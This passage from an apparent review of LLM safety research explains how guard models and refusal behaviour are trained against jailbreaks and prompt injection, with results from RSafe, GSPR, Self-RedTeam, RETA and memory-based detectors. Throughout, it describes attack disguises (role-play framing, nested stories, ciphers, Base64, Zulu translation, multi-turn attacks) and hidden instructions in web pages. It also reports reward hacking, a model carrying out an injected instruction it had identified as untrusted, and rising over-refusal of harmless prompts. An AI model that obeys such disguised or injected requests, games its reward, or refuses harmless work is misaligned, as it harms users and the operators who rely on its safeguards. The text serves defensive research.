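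The agent's advantage over a fixed threshold also shrinks on unfamiliar data. When Tong and colleagues trained the agent on WildGuard and tested it on ToxicChat, its F1 was 69.5%, just below the fixed threshold's 70.7%. When they trained it on ToxicChat and tested it on WildGuard, its F1 was 84.6%, compared with 83.9% for the fixed threshold and 86.8% for an agent trained on WildGuard. On XSTest, which has no training data of its own, agents trained on either dataset reached 92.0% to 92.5%, slightly above the fixed threshold's 91.5%.

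Even these transfer tests were easier than a test on unseen attacks, because the reference base contained prompts from both ToxicChat and WildGuard. An agent trained only on WildGuard could still compare each ToxicChat message with others from ToxicChat. More varied training did not always help. An agent trained on both sources scored 73.8% on ToxicChat, 5 points lower than one trained on ToxicChat alone.

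### Guard models that reason about a written policy

RLShield's agent returns a number, from which staff can learn very little about why the detector blocked a message. A guard model built on a language model can output a written explanation of its verdict. Developers usually train guard models by supervised fine-tuning on labelled messages. Zheng and colleagues argue that such models learn a fixed list of harms and often miss harms outside it. In one of their examples, a person asks how to move into an abandoned lodge without paying rent or being noticed. Google's guard model ShieldGemma did not flag the message, which fell outside the four categories of harm it was trained on.

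RSafe is a guard model that reads each message along with a written policy, a text stating what the operator forbids. The written policy used in training lists 18 categories, from violence to intellectual property. RSafe first writes out its reasoning about whether the message violates any of them, then gives the verdict "safe" or "unsafe" in a set format. It can check the protected model's replies in the same way. An operator can edit the written policy without retraining the guard.

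Zheng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on about 10,000 public examples. They rewarded two things, the required format and the correct verdict:

reward = w × format + (1 − w) × accuracy

Format and accuracy are each scored 0 or 1, and w sets their relative weight. The reasoning itself is not graded, but an output that breaks the format also scores 0 for accuracy, so a correct verdict without reasoning gets no reward.

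Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, extend this approach with a guard that must also name the category a message violates. During training, they vary the categories in the written policy, drawing on 167 policies from 19 classification schemes. The guard therefore has to read the policy it is given and can't rely on memorising one list.

GSPR also begins with supervised training. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the correct labels and asked it to write an explanation for each policy. After filtering, they used 1,383 of these explanations to teach the guard the desired form of reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

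reward = format × (w₁ × verdict + w₂ × category)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If both are 0.5, a guard that correctly classifies a message as unsafe but assigns the wrong category scores 0.5. The format term falls from 1 to 0.5 if the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as the reasoning, and to 0 if the output is repetitive, mixes languages or breaks the required layout.

### How GRPO works

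RSafe and GSPR both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that does without a critic. The guard produces several outputs for the same message, and GRPO compares the reward of each one with the group's average. The difference is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and G is the number of outputs in the group. GRPO then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

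Suppose the film service trains a guard with a written policy that forbids revealing endings. The message asks the assistant to play the screenwriter and read out the last page, and its label is "unsafe". The guard produces four outputs, and the format has a weight of 0.1.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that the last page contains the ending; "unsafe" | 1.0 | +0.475 |
| Reasons that role-play is harmless; "safe" | 0.1 | −0.425 |
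| Reasons that the framing hides a request for the ending; "unsafe" | 1.0 | +0.475 |
| Gives no reasoning; "unsafe" | 0.0 | −0.525 |

The average reward is 0.525. The first and third outputs become more likely, including the reasoning that led to their verdicts. The last output becomes less likely even though its verdict is correct, because it skipped the reasoning.

Some versions divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) explains. The standard deviation here is 0.55, so the advantages become about +0.86, −0.77, +0.86 and −0.95. Dividing gives more influence to groups whose rewards differ only slightly. RSafe and GSPR do not divide by the standard deviation.

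Two safeguards keep the guard from changing too abruptly. The first limits the ratio between a token's probability under the new guard and its probability under the guard that produced the outputs. If a token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3. With a limit of 1.2, GRPO counts the gain only up to 1.2, so raising the token's probability further in the same update brings no benefit. GSPR's training uses such a limit. The second safeguard penalises the guard for drifting from a frozen copy of the original model.

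If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the guard learns nothing from that message. This is reasonable when all the verdicts are correct, but it also happens when the guard is fooled every time. RSafe's training used groups of four, so if a guard recognises a certain disguise only 5% of the time, about 81% of its groups will contain no correct verdict (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Under GRPO, the guard therefore learns slowly from the attacks it most often misses. Supervised training does not have this problem, because the label supplies the right verdict.

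A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. GRPO gives every part of an output credit for the final reward, so an irrelevant argument that precedes the right verdict becomes more likely. To counter this, *TraceGuard* adds a reward when the labels on individual steps agree with the final verdict.

Aspects of the output that aren't rewarded can also get worse. When Li and colleagues retrained RSafe's method on Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, about 25% of its outputs mixed English and Chinese, compared with 0.04% for GSPR. GSPR also averaged 78 words per verdict, compared with 362 for the retrained RSafe. Length matters because the user has to wait while the guard generates its verdict.

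### Results on unfamiliar harms and attacks

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on WildGuardTest, which they had kept out of its training data, to see how it handles unfamiliar material. The dataset uses different categories of harm and includes adversarial prompts, such as a request for false quotations about climate change that claims to be set in a parallel universe. The table gives F1 in per cent for RSafe and Llama Guard.

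| Guard model | All prompts | Adversarial | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 77.2 | 60.9 | 87.2 |
| RSafe | 77.2 | 66.8 | 84.5 |
| RSafe with the dataset's own categories | 82.3 | 71.7 | 89.9 |

RSafe ties with Llama Guard overall, doing better on adversarial prompts and worse on plain ones. It still misses many adversarial attacks. The published accuracy, F1 and prompt counts imply that RSafe caught about 175 of the 337 harmful adversarial prompts (52%), with about 12 false alarms, while Llama Guard caught about 160.

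Replacing the 18 training categories with those of WildGuardTest improved RSafe's results on both kinds of prompt, without further training. However, the operator has to know which harms to list, and this test used the dataset's true categories, which is the best case. The test also scored the guard on its agreement with the dataset's labels, which can be questionable. In one example that Zheng and colleagues discuss, a question about Superman's home address is labelled as a request for private information.

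Li and colleagues tested GSPR on four datasets whose policies were not used in its training. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of the safe-or-unsafe verdict for guards built on two models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.89 | 92.70 |
| Supervised stage only | 90.18 | 92.15 |
| GRPO only | 91.02 | 92.06 |
| Both (GSPR) | 92.84 | 93.11 |

The improvement is about 6 points on Qwen2.5 but only 0.4 points on Qwen3, which was already nearly as accurate without any training. Either stage alone made Qwen3 slightly worse. GSPR helped more with naming the violated category, where accuracy rose from 54% to 80% on Qwen2.5 and from 76% to 80% on Qwen3.

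More than four-fifths of the average gain on Qwen2.5 comes from one dataset, HEx-PHI, where accuracy rose from 78% to 97%. The accuracy and F1 figures for HEx-PHI imply that all its prompts are harmful, so a guard could score 100% there by flagging everything. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also includes harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.4%. Part of the apparent gain in generalisation may therefore come from a greater tendency to flag prompts as unsafe.

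### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training

RSafe's results show that reinforcement learning can work with relatively few labels. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 72.8%, compared with 70.8% for GuardReasoner, a guard model that had supervised training on 127,000 examples with written reasoning. On a set of replies to XSTest prompts, however, GuardReasoner scored 87.5% and RSafe 81.6%. The two guards also started from different models, so they differ in more than their training method.

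Zheng and colleagues' ablation compares RSafe with the same model before training. F1 rose from 66.8% to 72.8% on ToxicChat and from 37.4% to 81.6% on the XSTest replies. The training helped, but supervised training on the same 10,000 examples might have helped too. In GSPR, adding GRPO after the supervised stage raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on familiar datasets from 81.9% to 85.7%. However, the supervised stage had used only 1,383 examples, while GRPO drew on the wider training data, so the extra data may explain some of the gain.

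*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning more directly, on three real moderation tasks. It reports that reinforcement learning needed as little as a tenth to a hundredth of the data, and that its advantage was substantial when labels were scarce. This is useful where experts have to label each example. The paper also describes several ways the training went wrong, including reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly.

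Recent guard models often combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard for policies that users write, starts with supervised training and then uses reinforcement learning to refine its verdicts. An unrelated guard of the same name, *AdaGuard* (2026), follows the same order and adds a reward for reasoning only where it improves the verdict.

The second stage can still make a guard worse. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a guard that earned nearly perfect rewards during reinforcement learning but became less accurate on harmless messages in testing. This happened when the harmless messages in the second stage resembled those in the first. The researchers therefore required some of the harmless datasets in the second stage to be new to the guard.

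Results from a related task suggest that reinforcement learning may make a detector worse at catching unseen types of attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a language model to review security alerts and close those that were harmless. After supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack that were absent from its training data. Further training with GRPO, in six separate runs from this model, raised that share to between 43% and 86%. For familiar types of attack, the share rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%. The suggested explanation is that the reward favoured closing an alert whenever the model considered an attack unlikely, and it considered unseen attacks the least likely.

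## What does a defender gain by training against a learning attacker?

Developers trained RSafe and GSPR on fixed collections of messages. Once a guard catches every attack in such a collection, it has nothing more to learn from it, while real attackers move on to other disguises. Dinan and colleagues dealt with this by asking crowdworkers for new attacks after each round. A language model can write these attacks instead. Developers reward it for prompts that defeat the current defender and reward the defender for resisting them, so training becomes a game between two learning players.

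### The objective

The attacker is a policy that writes prompts, and the defender is a policy that replies to them. A referee, usually another trained model, scores each exchange. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a score r between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and useful reply can score more. The objective is:

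min over π_A, max over π_D: E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

Here π_A and π_D are the policies of the attacker and the defender, y_A is the prompt, y_D is the reply, and E is the average over the prompts and replies that the two policies produce. The defender tries to raise this average and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

Developers can train the attacker and defender in turn, each against a frozen copy of the other, or update both at every step. Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, takes the second approach. It is a form of self-play that uses one language model for both roles, with a different instruction for each. It needs little more memory than ordinary training because there is only one set of weights.

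### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round starts with a plain request, called a seed. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seeds from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half are harmful, and the rest are harmless but resemble harmful ones. For the film assistant, a harmful seed might be "Tell me how the thriller ends", and a harmless one "Tell me how to lay out the last page of a script".

The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the seed. If the request is harmful, the model disguises it but keeps its aim. If the request is harmless, the model makes it look like an attack. The seed about the thriller might become the screenwriter message. The same model then replies as the defender. It reasons in writing before it rewrites or replies, but in each role it can't see its reasoning from the other.

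The referee, an open guard model called WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains a set amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If each amount is 1 and the assistant gives away the ending, the defender scores −2 and the attacker +2.

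Two further rewards are not part of the zero-sum game. Both players earn a reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns another if the rewritten prompt has the same label as its seed. Without this second reward, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts, and the defender could then do well by refusing everything.

Finally, the training algorithm updates the shared weights. It works much like GRPO but compares each reward with the average for that role. The update makes the model more likely to use the disguise when it attacks and less likely to give away the ending when it defends. Half of the seeds skip the attacker and go straight to the defender, so it keeps training on plain requests.

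Self-play alone made the models safer but worse at ordinary tasks. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares replies to general instructions with those of a stronger model, the win rate of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore added supervised training on 30,000 harmless prompts with replies from the original model, which brought the win rate to 38.1%.

### The scores behind "up to 95%"

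Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama without its safety training. They report that Self-RedTeam improved safety by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks in models that already had safety training. The 95% matches Llama's drop in attack success rate from 6.3% to 0.3% on the plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest. Llama already refused most of these requests, so the large relative improvement meant only six fewer successful attacks per hundred attempts. The table gives attack success rates (%) before and after training.

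| Test prompts | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, plain | 2.2 → 0.0 | 6.3 → 0.3 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 16.9 → 8.0 | 23.7 → 9.4 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 13.1 → 6.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 |
| "Do Anything Now" role-play jailbreaks | 21.7 → 10.6 | 54.0 → 23.9 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 74.2 → 37.2 | 67.5 → 21.4 |

On jailbreaks, the relative improvement is smaller but many more attacks fail. Qwen2.5-14B still complied with more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks after training, and the 7B version with almost half. The training also made the models more likely to refuse harmless prompts that look like attacks. Llama answered 98.4% of these before training and 93.6% afterwards, while the version without safety training fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

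All these test prompts come from outside the training game, although WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds. Because the prompts are fixed and do not adapt to the new defender, Liu and colleagues also ran three automated attacks that revise their prompts against the trained model. Against Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model refines a jailbreak after each failure, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by mutation and selection, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%.

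X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, remained much more successful. In a test with 50 harmful goals, its success rate fell from 76% to 66% on the 14B model and from 88% to 80% on the 7B model. The attacker sends only one message in each round of Self-RedTeam, so the defender never trains against multi-turn attacks.

### Does the attacker have to learn?

Liu and colleagues trained the model in one role at a time to see what each role contributes. An attacker trained against a fixed defender mostly repeated one tactic. When GPT-4o sorted about 250 of its attacks by tactic, 86% embedded the request in a detailed story. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for only 30% of attacks. A fixed defender never learns to resist the first tactic that works, so training puts little pressure on the attacker to find another.

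The other comparison used a defender trained on fixed prompts. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, and both cases include the additional supervised training.

| Model | WildJailbreak: fixed prompts | WildJailbreak: self-play | HarmBench: fixed prompts | HarmBench: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

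Self-play did better than training on fixed prompts on WildJailbreak for all three models, but on HarmBench it helped only Qwen2.5-14B. The advantage was larger without the supervised training. For example, Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak without it was 14.0% with self-play and 34.5% with fixed prompts. But self-play also reduced the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that Llama answered, from 95.2% to 85.2%, so some of the extra safety came from refusing more often.

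These comparisons do not show how much the attacker's learning matters. The fixed prompts were the plain seeds, so the defender trained on them apparently saw no disguised requests during training. Self-play also gave the defender 50% more training examples. An attacker that rewrote the seeds but never improved would be a better comparison, because the two defenders would then differ only in whether their opponent learned.

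### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues base their method on a theorem about Nash equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. According to the theorem, the defender at such an equilibrium gives a safe reply to every possible prompt.

The proof starts from an assumed equilibrium in which the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score at −1, the lowest possible. At an equilibrium the attacker already does as well as it can, so the average there must also be −1. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies are not an equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption.

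Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. They stopped training after 200 steps, when the models still complied with many jailbreaks. If the theorem's other premises hold, those failures show that the models had not reached equilibrium.

The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, but in training the defender gets no practice on prompts that the attacker never writes. Self-RedTeam's attacker only rewrites seeds, and a penalty keeps it close to the original model, which would almost never write gibberish strings like GCG's. Safety training can restrict the attacker further. In a sample of 4,527 attempts, Llama refused to write the attack 25% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the Qwen models.

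"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the referee. If WildGuard labels a harmful reply as harmless, the defender earns a reward for it and learns to repeat it. To check whether the gains depended on the referee, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different guard, Qwen3Guard, and still scored the tests with WildGuard. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% after training with WildGuard. The three automated attacks also used other judges. These results make it unlikely that the defender had merely learned WildGuard's quirks, although different judges can make the same mistakes.

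### A game that cycles

Even with a perfect referee, the players may never settle on fixed strategies. Suppose the film assistant can't yet tell a disguised request for an ending from a harmless question about scripts, so it must treat both the same way. If each of Self-RedTeam's two main rewards is 1, the defender's scores are as follows, and the attacker's are the reverse.

| | Attacker sends a harmful request | Attacker sends a harmless request |
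|---|---|---|
| Defender refuses | +2 | 0 |
| Defender answers | −2 | +2 |

If the defender refuses everything, the attacker does best by sending harmless requests. The defender can then raise its score from 0 to 2 by answering. The attacker switches to harmful requests, the defender goes back to refusing, and the cycle starts again, so the defender's safety depends on when the developer stops training.

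This game has an equilibrium, in which the attacker sends harmful requests a third of the time and the defender refuses two-thirds of all requests. Refusing then gives the defender an average of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3, and answering gives the same average, 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 2 = 2/3. But the defender still gives away the ending in a third of the harmful cases. The theorem avoids this outcome by assuming that the defender can choose a separate, fixed reply to each prompt. A real defender first has to learn to tell the prompts apart, and changing the rewards cannot substitute for that ability.

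### Two attempts to prove convergence

In an earlier method, GPO, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) used separate models for the attacker and defender and trained them alternately, the defender for 200 steps and the attacker for 400. Their paper, *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, proves that the average of all the policies from T rounds approaches an equilibrium as T grows. The distance from equilibrium, measured by how much the players could still gain by changing policy, has an upper bound proportional to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. In the film example, the average can approach the equilibrium even if the current defender keeps switching between refusing and answering. The theorem does not cover the last model, which is the one a developer normally releases. The proof also assumes that each player finds its best possible policy in every round.

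In the experiments, training against a learning attacker helped much more when the attacker was also rewarded for variety. On 2,000 prompts from successful attacks that Anthropic had collected, the attack success rate was 10.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed prompts, 9.3% after training against a learning attacker, and 4.5% when that attacker was also rewarded for variety. Zheng and colleagues also tested the defender on types of jailbreak kept out of training, and the three rates were 16.7%, 15.4% and 10.4%. Both tests used attacks from outside the game, but the prompts were fixed, so neither test measures how well GPO's defender would resist someone who adapts to it.

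DuoGuard applies the game to a guard model. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a small guard for several languages, although most labelled safety data are in English. A generator takes a labelled example and writes new versions of it in a chosen language. Its reward is the guard's error on the new text, −log p, where p is the probability that the guard assigns to the correct label. The reward is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

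The developers take pairs of generated texts, one that the guard misclassified and one that it classified correctly, and train the generator to prefer the misclassified one. They add the misclassified texts to the training data and retrain the guard from scratch on the whole collection. Earlier attacks stay in the data, so the guard is less likely to forget them. But the generator must preserve the original label. If it turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the guard correctly classifies it as safe, the procedure counts this as an error and trains the guard on the wrong label. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by using separate instructions for safe and unsafe examples and by filtering the output.

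They also prove that an idealised version of the game converges to an equilibrium if a penalty on the generator, β, has a suitable value. The penalty keeps the generator close to its original version:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(−log p / β)

Suppose the generator originally writes two texts equally often, and the guard gives one a p of 0.1 and the other a p of 0.9. If β is 1, the generator becomes nine times as likely to write the first text as the second. If β is 10, it becomes only about 1.25 times as likely. A large penalty therefore makes play steadier by limiting how far the attacker can change, but the resulting guarantee covers only this restricted attacker.

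Deng and colleagues tested DuoGuard on six safety benchmarks, translating four of them from English. A version with half a billion parameters outperformed larger guard models by nearly 10% on the English benchmarks and ran 4.5 times as fast. The benchmark messages came from outside the training game, but they were fixed rather than adapted to the guard. The other guards were also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training against a learning generator.

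### Training a defender to finish the user's task

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, a defence for assistants that use tools. RETA targets prompt injection, but training it involves the same problem of finding sufficiently varied attacks. It trains the attacker and defender separately. The attacker first learns against a frozen, undefended model, and the researchers save every attack that works. The defender then trains on this archive, so the two never respond to each other's improvements.

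A pilot experiment by He and colleagues showed why variety in the training attacks matters. They added attacks from an existing learning attacker, RL-Hammer, to a set of hand-written ones and trained a defender on both. Its average failure rate on unseen fixed attacks was 20%, compared with 33% without a defence, but the success rate of one family of attacks rose from 26% to 31%. RL-Hammer's attacks had concentrated on two templates. RETA therefore keeps a list of the strategies that have already worked, updates it every 50 steps, and gives the attacker an extra reward for attacks that the listed strategies do not explain well.

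Refusal is often a good reply to a jailbreak, but when the attack is hidden in a page the assistant is using, refusing can leave the user's legitimate task undone. For example, a user might ask an assistant to book the cheapest seat on a cinema's page that contains a hidden instruction to buy a membership. An assistant that rejects the whole page avoids the membership but does not book the seat. To prepare the defender for such cases, He and colleagues collected runs in which the original model had completed both the user's task and the attacker's. They had the model rewrite these runs so that it completed only the user's task and explained why each action followed from that task. During later reinforcement learning, the defender received separate rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and giving sound reasons for its actions.

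He and colleagues then tested RETA against six kinds of attack that were not used in its training, all of which revised the hidden instruction based on the defended assistant's behaviour. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.9%, compared with 12.5% for MetaSecAlign, an earlier trained defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 14.2% to 3.8%, compared with 5.0% for MetaSecAlign. The test used only 40 cases per model, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, so one case changes a single attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

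The ablation suggests that learned attacks are better for training a defender than hand-written ones. Against a genetic search, the most successful of the six attacks, a defender trained only on hand-written attacks failed in 50% of cases. Training on the archive of learned attacks reduced this to 17.5%, and the full method to 7.5%. The archive-trained defender had no opponent that responded to it, so a varied collection of learned attacks may provide much of the benefit of training against an attacker that adapts.

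RETA still made Qwen3-4B somewhat less useful. Under the adaptive attacks, the model completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA, compared with 57.5% without a defence and 69.2% with MetaSecAlign. He and colleagues found that the model sometimes rejected information from a web page or other tool even though the user's task depended on it. In some of the attacks that succeeded, the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out.

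## Can a defence learn from new attacks after deployment?

The defenders in Self-RedTeam and RETA stop learning when training ends, so they cannot adapt to disguises that users find later. A defence that updates after release has to detect that an attack succeeded, generalise from it to similar attacks, change its behaviour, and check that harmless messages still get through.

Suppose the film service reviews yesterday's conversations and finds that the screenwriter message got the assistant to reveal an ending. Blocking that exact message achieves little, because the next user can ask the assistant to play the director. Blocking all role-play stops the attack but also turns away film students. The defence needs to learn a rule that covers more than the exact message but less than all role-play, possibly from a single example.

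### Rapid response from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this loop in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a defence that withstands every attack from the start. They assumed that an operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after the reply has gone out, for instance through human review, but not while the model is writing it. They simulated six kinds of attack, including ciphers and a gradual approach over several turns, and gave each defence as few as one successful example of each kind.

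To generalise from an example attack, Peng and colleagues had a language model summarise the attack's strategy and write new prompts that applied it to other harmful requests. They call this proliferation, and generated 1,000 prompts for each kind of attack. They then compared five ways of using the prompts. The most successful was fine-tuning a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless messages. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote regular expressions to detect the jailbreaks. It had up to five attempts for each jailbreak, and revised any pattern that missed the jailbreak or matched a message on a list of harmless ones.

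With one example of each kind of attack, fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as Morse code where the known attacks had used other ciphers. The regular expressions cut attack success more than 15-fold on the same kind of prompt but lost much more of their effect on altered versions than fine-tuning did. These results do not cover entirely new kinds of attack, because every altered version belonged to a kind that the defence had seen.

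Much of the benefit came from the generated prompts. Attacks on a guard fine-tuned only on the observed jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with all the generated prompts. Some of these prompts were faulty. For example, when asked to adapt a jailbreak to a request for a home-made bomb, the model wrote a harmless request for a household device to warn the community of an emergency. A guard trained on many such prompts may learn to block the wording of a jailbreak even when the request is harmless.

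Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep refusals at their previous level, and found that refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly. But the harmless messages used for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, with inappropriate content filtered out. The test therefore provides little evidence about harmless requests that resemble attacks.

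### A memory of past attacks

Fine-tuning requires a new round of training for every update. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, avoid this with MAAG, a detector that stores records of past messages and consults them when a new one arrives. They compare it to the way an immune system recognises a pathogen it has met before. MAAG handles a message in three stages:

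1. **Comparison with memory.** A language model processes the message, and MAAG takes the activations at the last token, in the layer where stored attacks and harmless messages differ most. It finds the most similar stored attacks and the most similar stored harmless messages, and averages each group. If the new message has a similarity of 0.82 to the attack average and 0.75 to the harmless average, MAAG labels it a jailbreak.
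2. **Simulated reply.** An agent based on GPT-4o mini uses this label to draft an answer or a refusal. A second agent checks whether the draft helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless, and can ask for another attempt.
3. **Update.** MAAG stores the activations with the final verdict. New entries first go into a short-term memory, which the comparison ignores. Only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples move to long-term memory.

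Because the reply is only a simulation, MAAG can learn from an attack before it succeeds against the protected model.

Leng and colleagues tested MAAG with five open models and 850 prompts from each of six attacks. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DrAttack (which splits a request into parts that look harmless), one that encodes the request in Base64, and one that translates it into Zulu. The table shows the percentage of attacks that MAAG caught.

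| Attack | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| AutoDAN | 95 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| PAIR | 93 | 88 | 98 | 76 | 78 |
| DrAttack | 86 | 84 | 98 | 65 | 96 |
| Base64 | 95 | 91 | 91 | 60 | 100 |
| Zulu | 92 | 19 | 65 | 19 | 32 |

On the Llama-3-8B prompts, MAAG caught 83% of attacks on average and Llama Guard caught 52%. Leng and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but their F1 scores for MAAG match a test that contains only attacks, so the figures are recall and do not measure false alarms. The researchers report few false alarms in separate tests that included harmless messages.

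The ablation, on Llama-2-7B, raises doubts about how much the memory contributes. Without the comparison stage, the two agents caught an average of 71% of attacks, slightly more than the full system's 70%. The memory raised recall on PAIR from 57% to 76% but lowered it on Base64 from 88% to 60%. On its own, the comparison caught no Base64 attacks, so its wrong labels may have caused the agents to miss more of them.

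Leng and colleagues also ran up to ten rounds of attacks and found that detection improved as the memory grew but stayed flat when the memory was not updated. This is more direct evidence of learning, but they do not say whether later rounds used new prompts, and recognising a prompt already in memory is much easier than recognising a variation on it. The added delay of on the order of ten seconds per message would also be noticeable in a conversation.

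### Rules that the system writes itself

Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, store written rules instead of activations. The memory starts empty, and the protected model's weights never change. For each message, the system works as follows:

1. A language model labels the message by its structure and not its topic. The label is "benign", the name of a known structure, or "other".
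2. The system retrieves up to two rules with that label, or similar rules if none has it. Messages labelled "benign" skip this step.
3. Based on these rules, the system decides whether to answer, refuse mildly or refuse outright, and the protected model replies accordingly.
4. A language model rates the reply for harm from 1 to 10. If the rating is at least 7 and the message was not labelled "benign", the system writes a new rule about the message's structure.
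5. The system discards duplicate rules and keeps at most four for each label.

In one example, a user asks for a story whose characters invent further stories, five layers deep, and work out how to exploit software weaknesses. The model complies, and the system writes a rule against giving detailed instructions in response to nested role-play. A later message uses the same layers of stories to ask about giving children access to firearms. The rule also applies to this new topic, and the model refuses.

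Hu and Hooi tested the defence on harmful requests from AdvBench, disguised using four families of attack. DeepInception places the request inside nested stories, CodeChameleon encrypts it and presents it as a coding task, ReNeLLM embeds it in tasks such as completing a program, and FlipAttack reverses the text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent without and with the defence, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

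| Attack family | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6 → 3.5 | 28.0 → 3.1 | 25.7 → 0.1 |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0 → 1.4 | 58.0 → 1.9 | 5.1 → 0.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0 → 1.1 | 20.7 → 0.8 | 28.5 → 0.1 |
| FlipAttack | 30.4 → 0.4 | 45.0 → 0.2 | 10.3 → 0.1 |

The figures include attacks that succeeded before the system had written any rules. On Gemini, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20 messages. The 0.1% results can't come from a single pass through AdvBench, because one success among its 520 requests would be 0.19%.

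Attacks in each family put different requests into much the same structure, so later ones are easy to recognise once the system has a rule for the first. The test therefore shows that the system learns quickly from a repeated attack, but not whether rules about one family help against another. Results this good may not require a memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate across the four families was 1.6% with the rule memory and 2.0% with AegisLLM, a multi-agent defence that keeps nothing between messages.

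Hu and Hooi's own test shows that over-refusal increases as the memory grows, although they state in the abstract that it does not. With an empty memory, Qwen2.5-7B refused 3.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest (9 of 250), the same as without the defence. After the system had accumulated rules about all four families, the model refused 9.6% (24 of 250). Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the classifier, which mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks, and not to the growth of the memory. But such a mistake causes no refusal until the memory contains a rule to apply, so both contribute. Two measurements can't show whether the rate would level off or keep rising with more rules.

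The system also cannot learn from attacks that the classifier misses. If the classifier labels the screenwriter message "benign", the system writes no rule, even when the assistant gives away the ending, so the same message can keep working.

This design is both rule-based and adaptive, because it applies explicit rules that a model writes in response to attacks. Peng and colleagues' regular expressions combine the two in a similar way. Staff can read and delete rules in both systems, but Hu and Hooi's system relies on a language model to decide which rules apply. It made about three times as many model calls as an unprotected model and took 43% longer to respond.

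### Teaching the defence the wrong lesson

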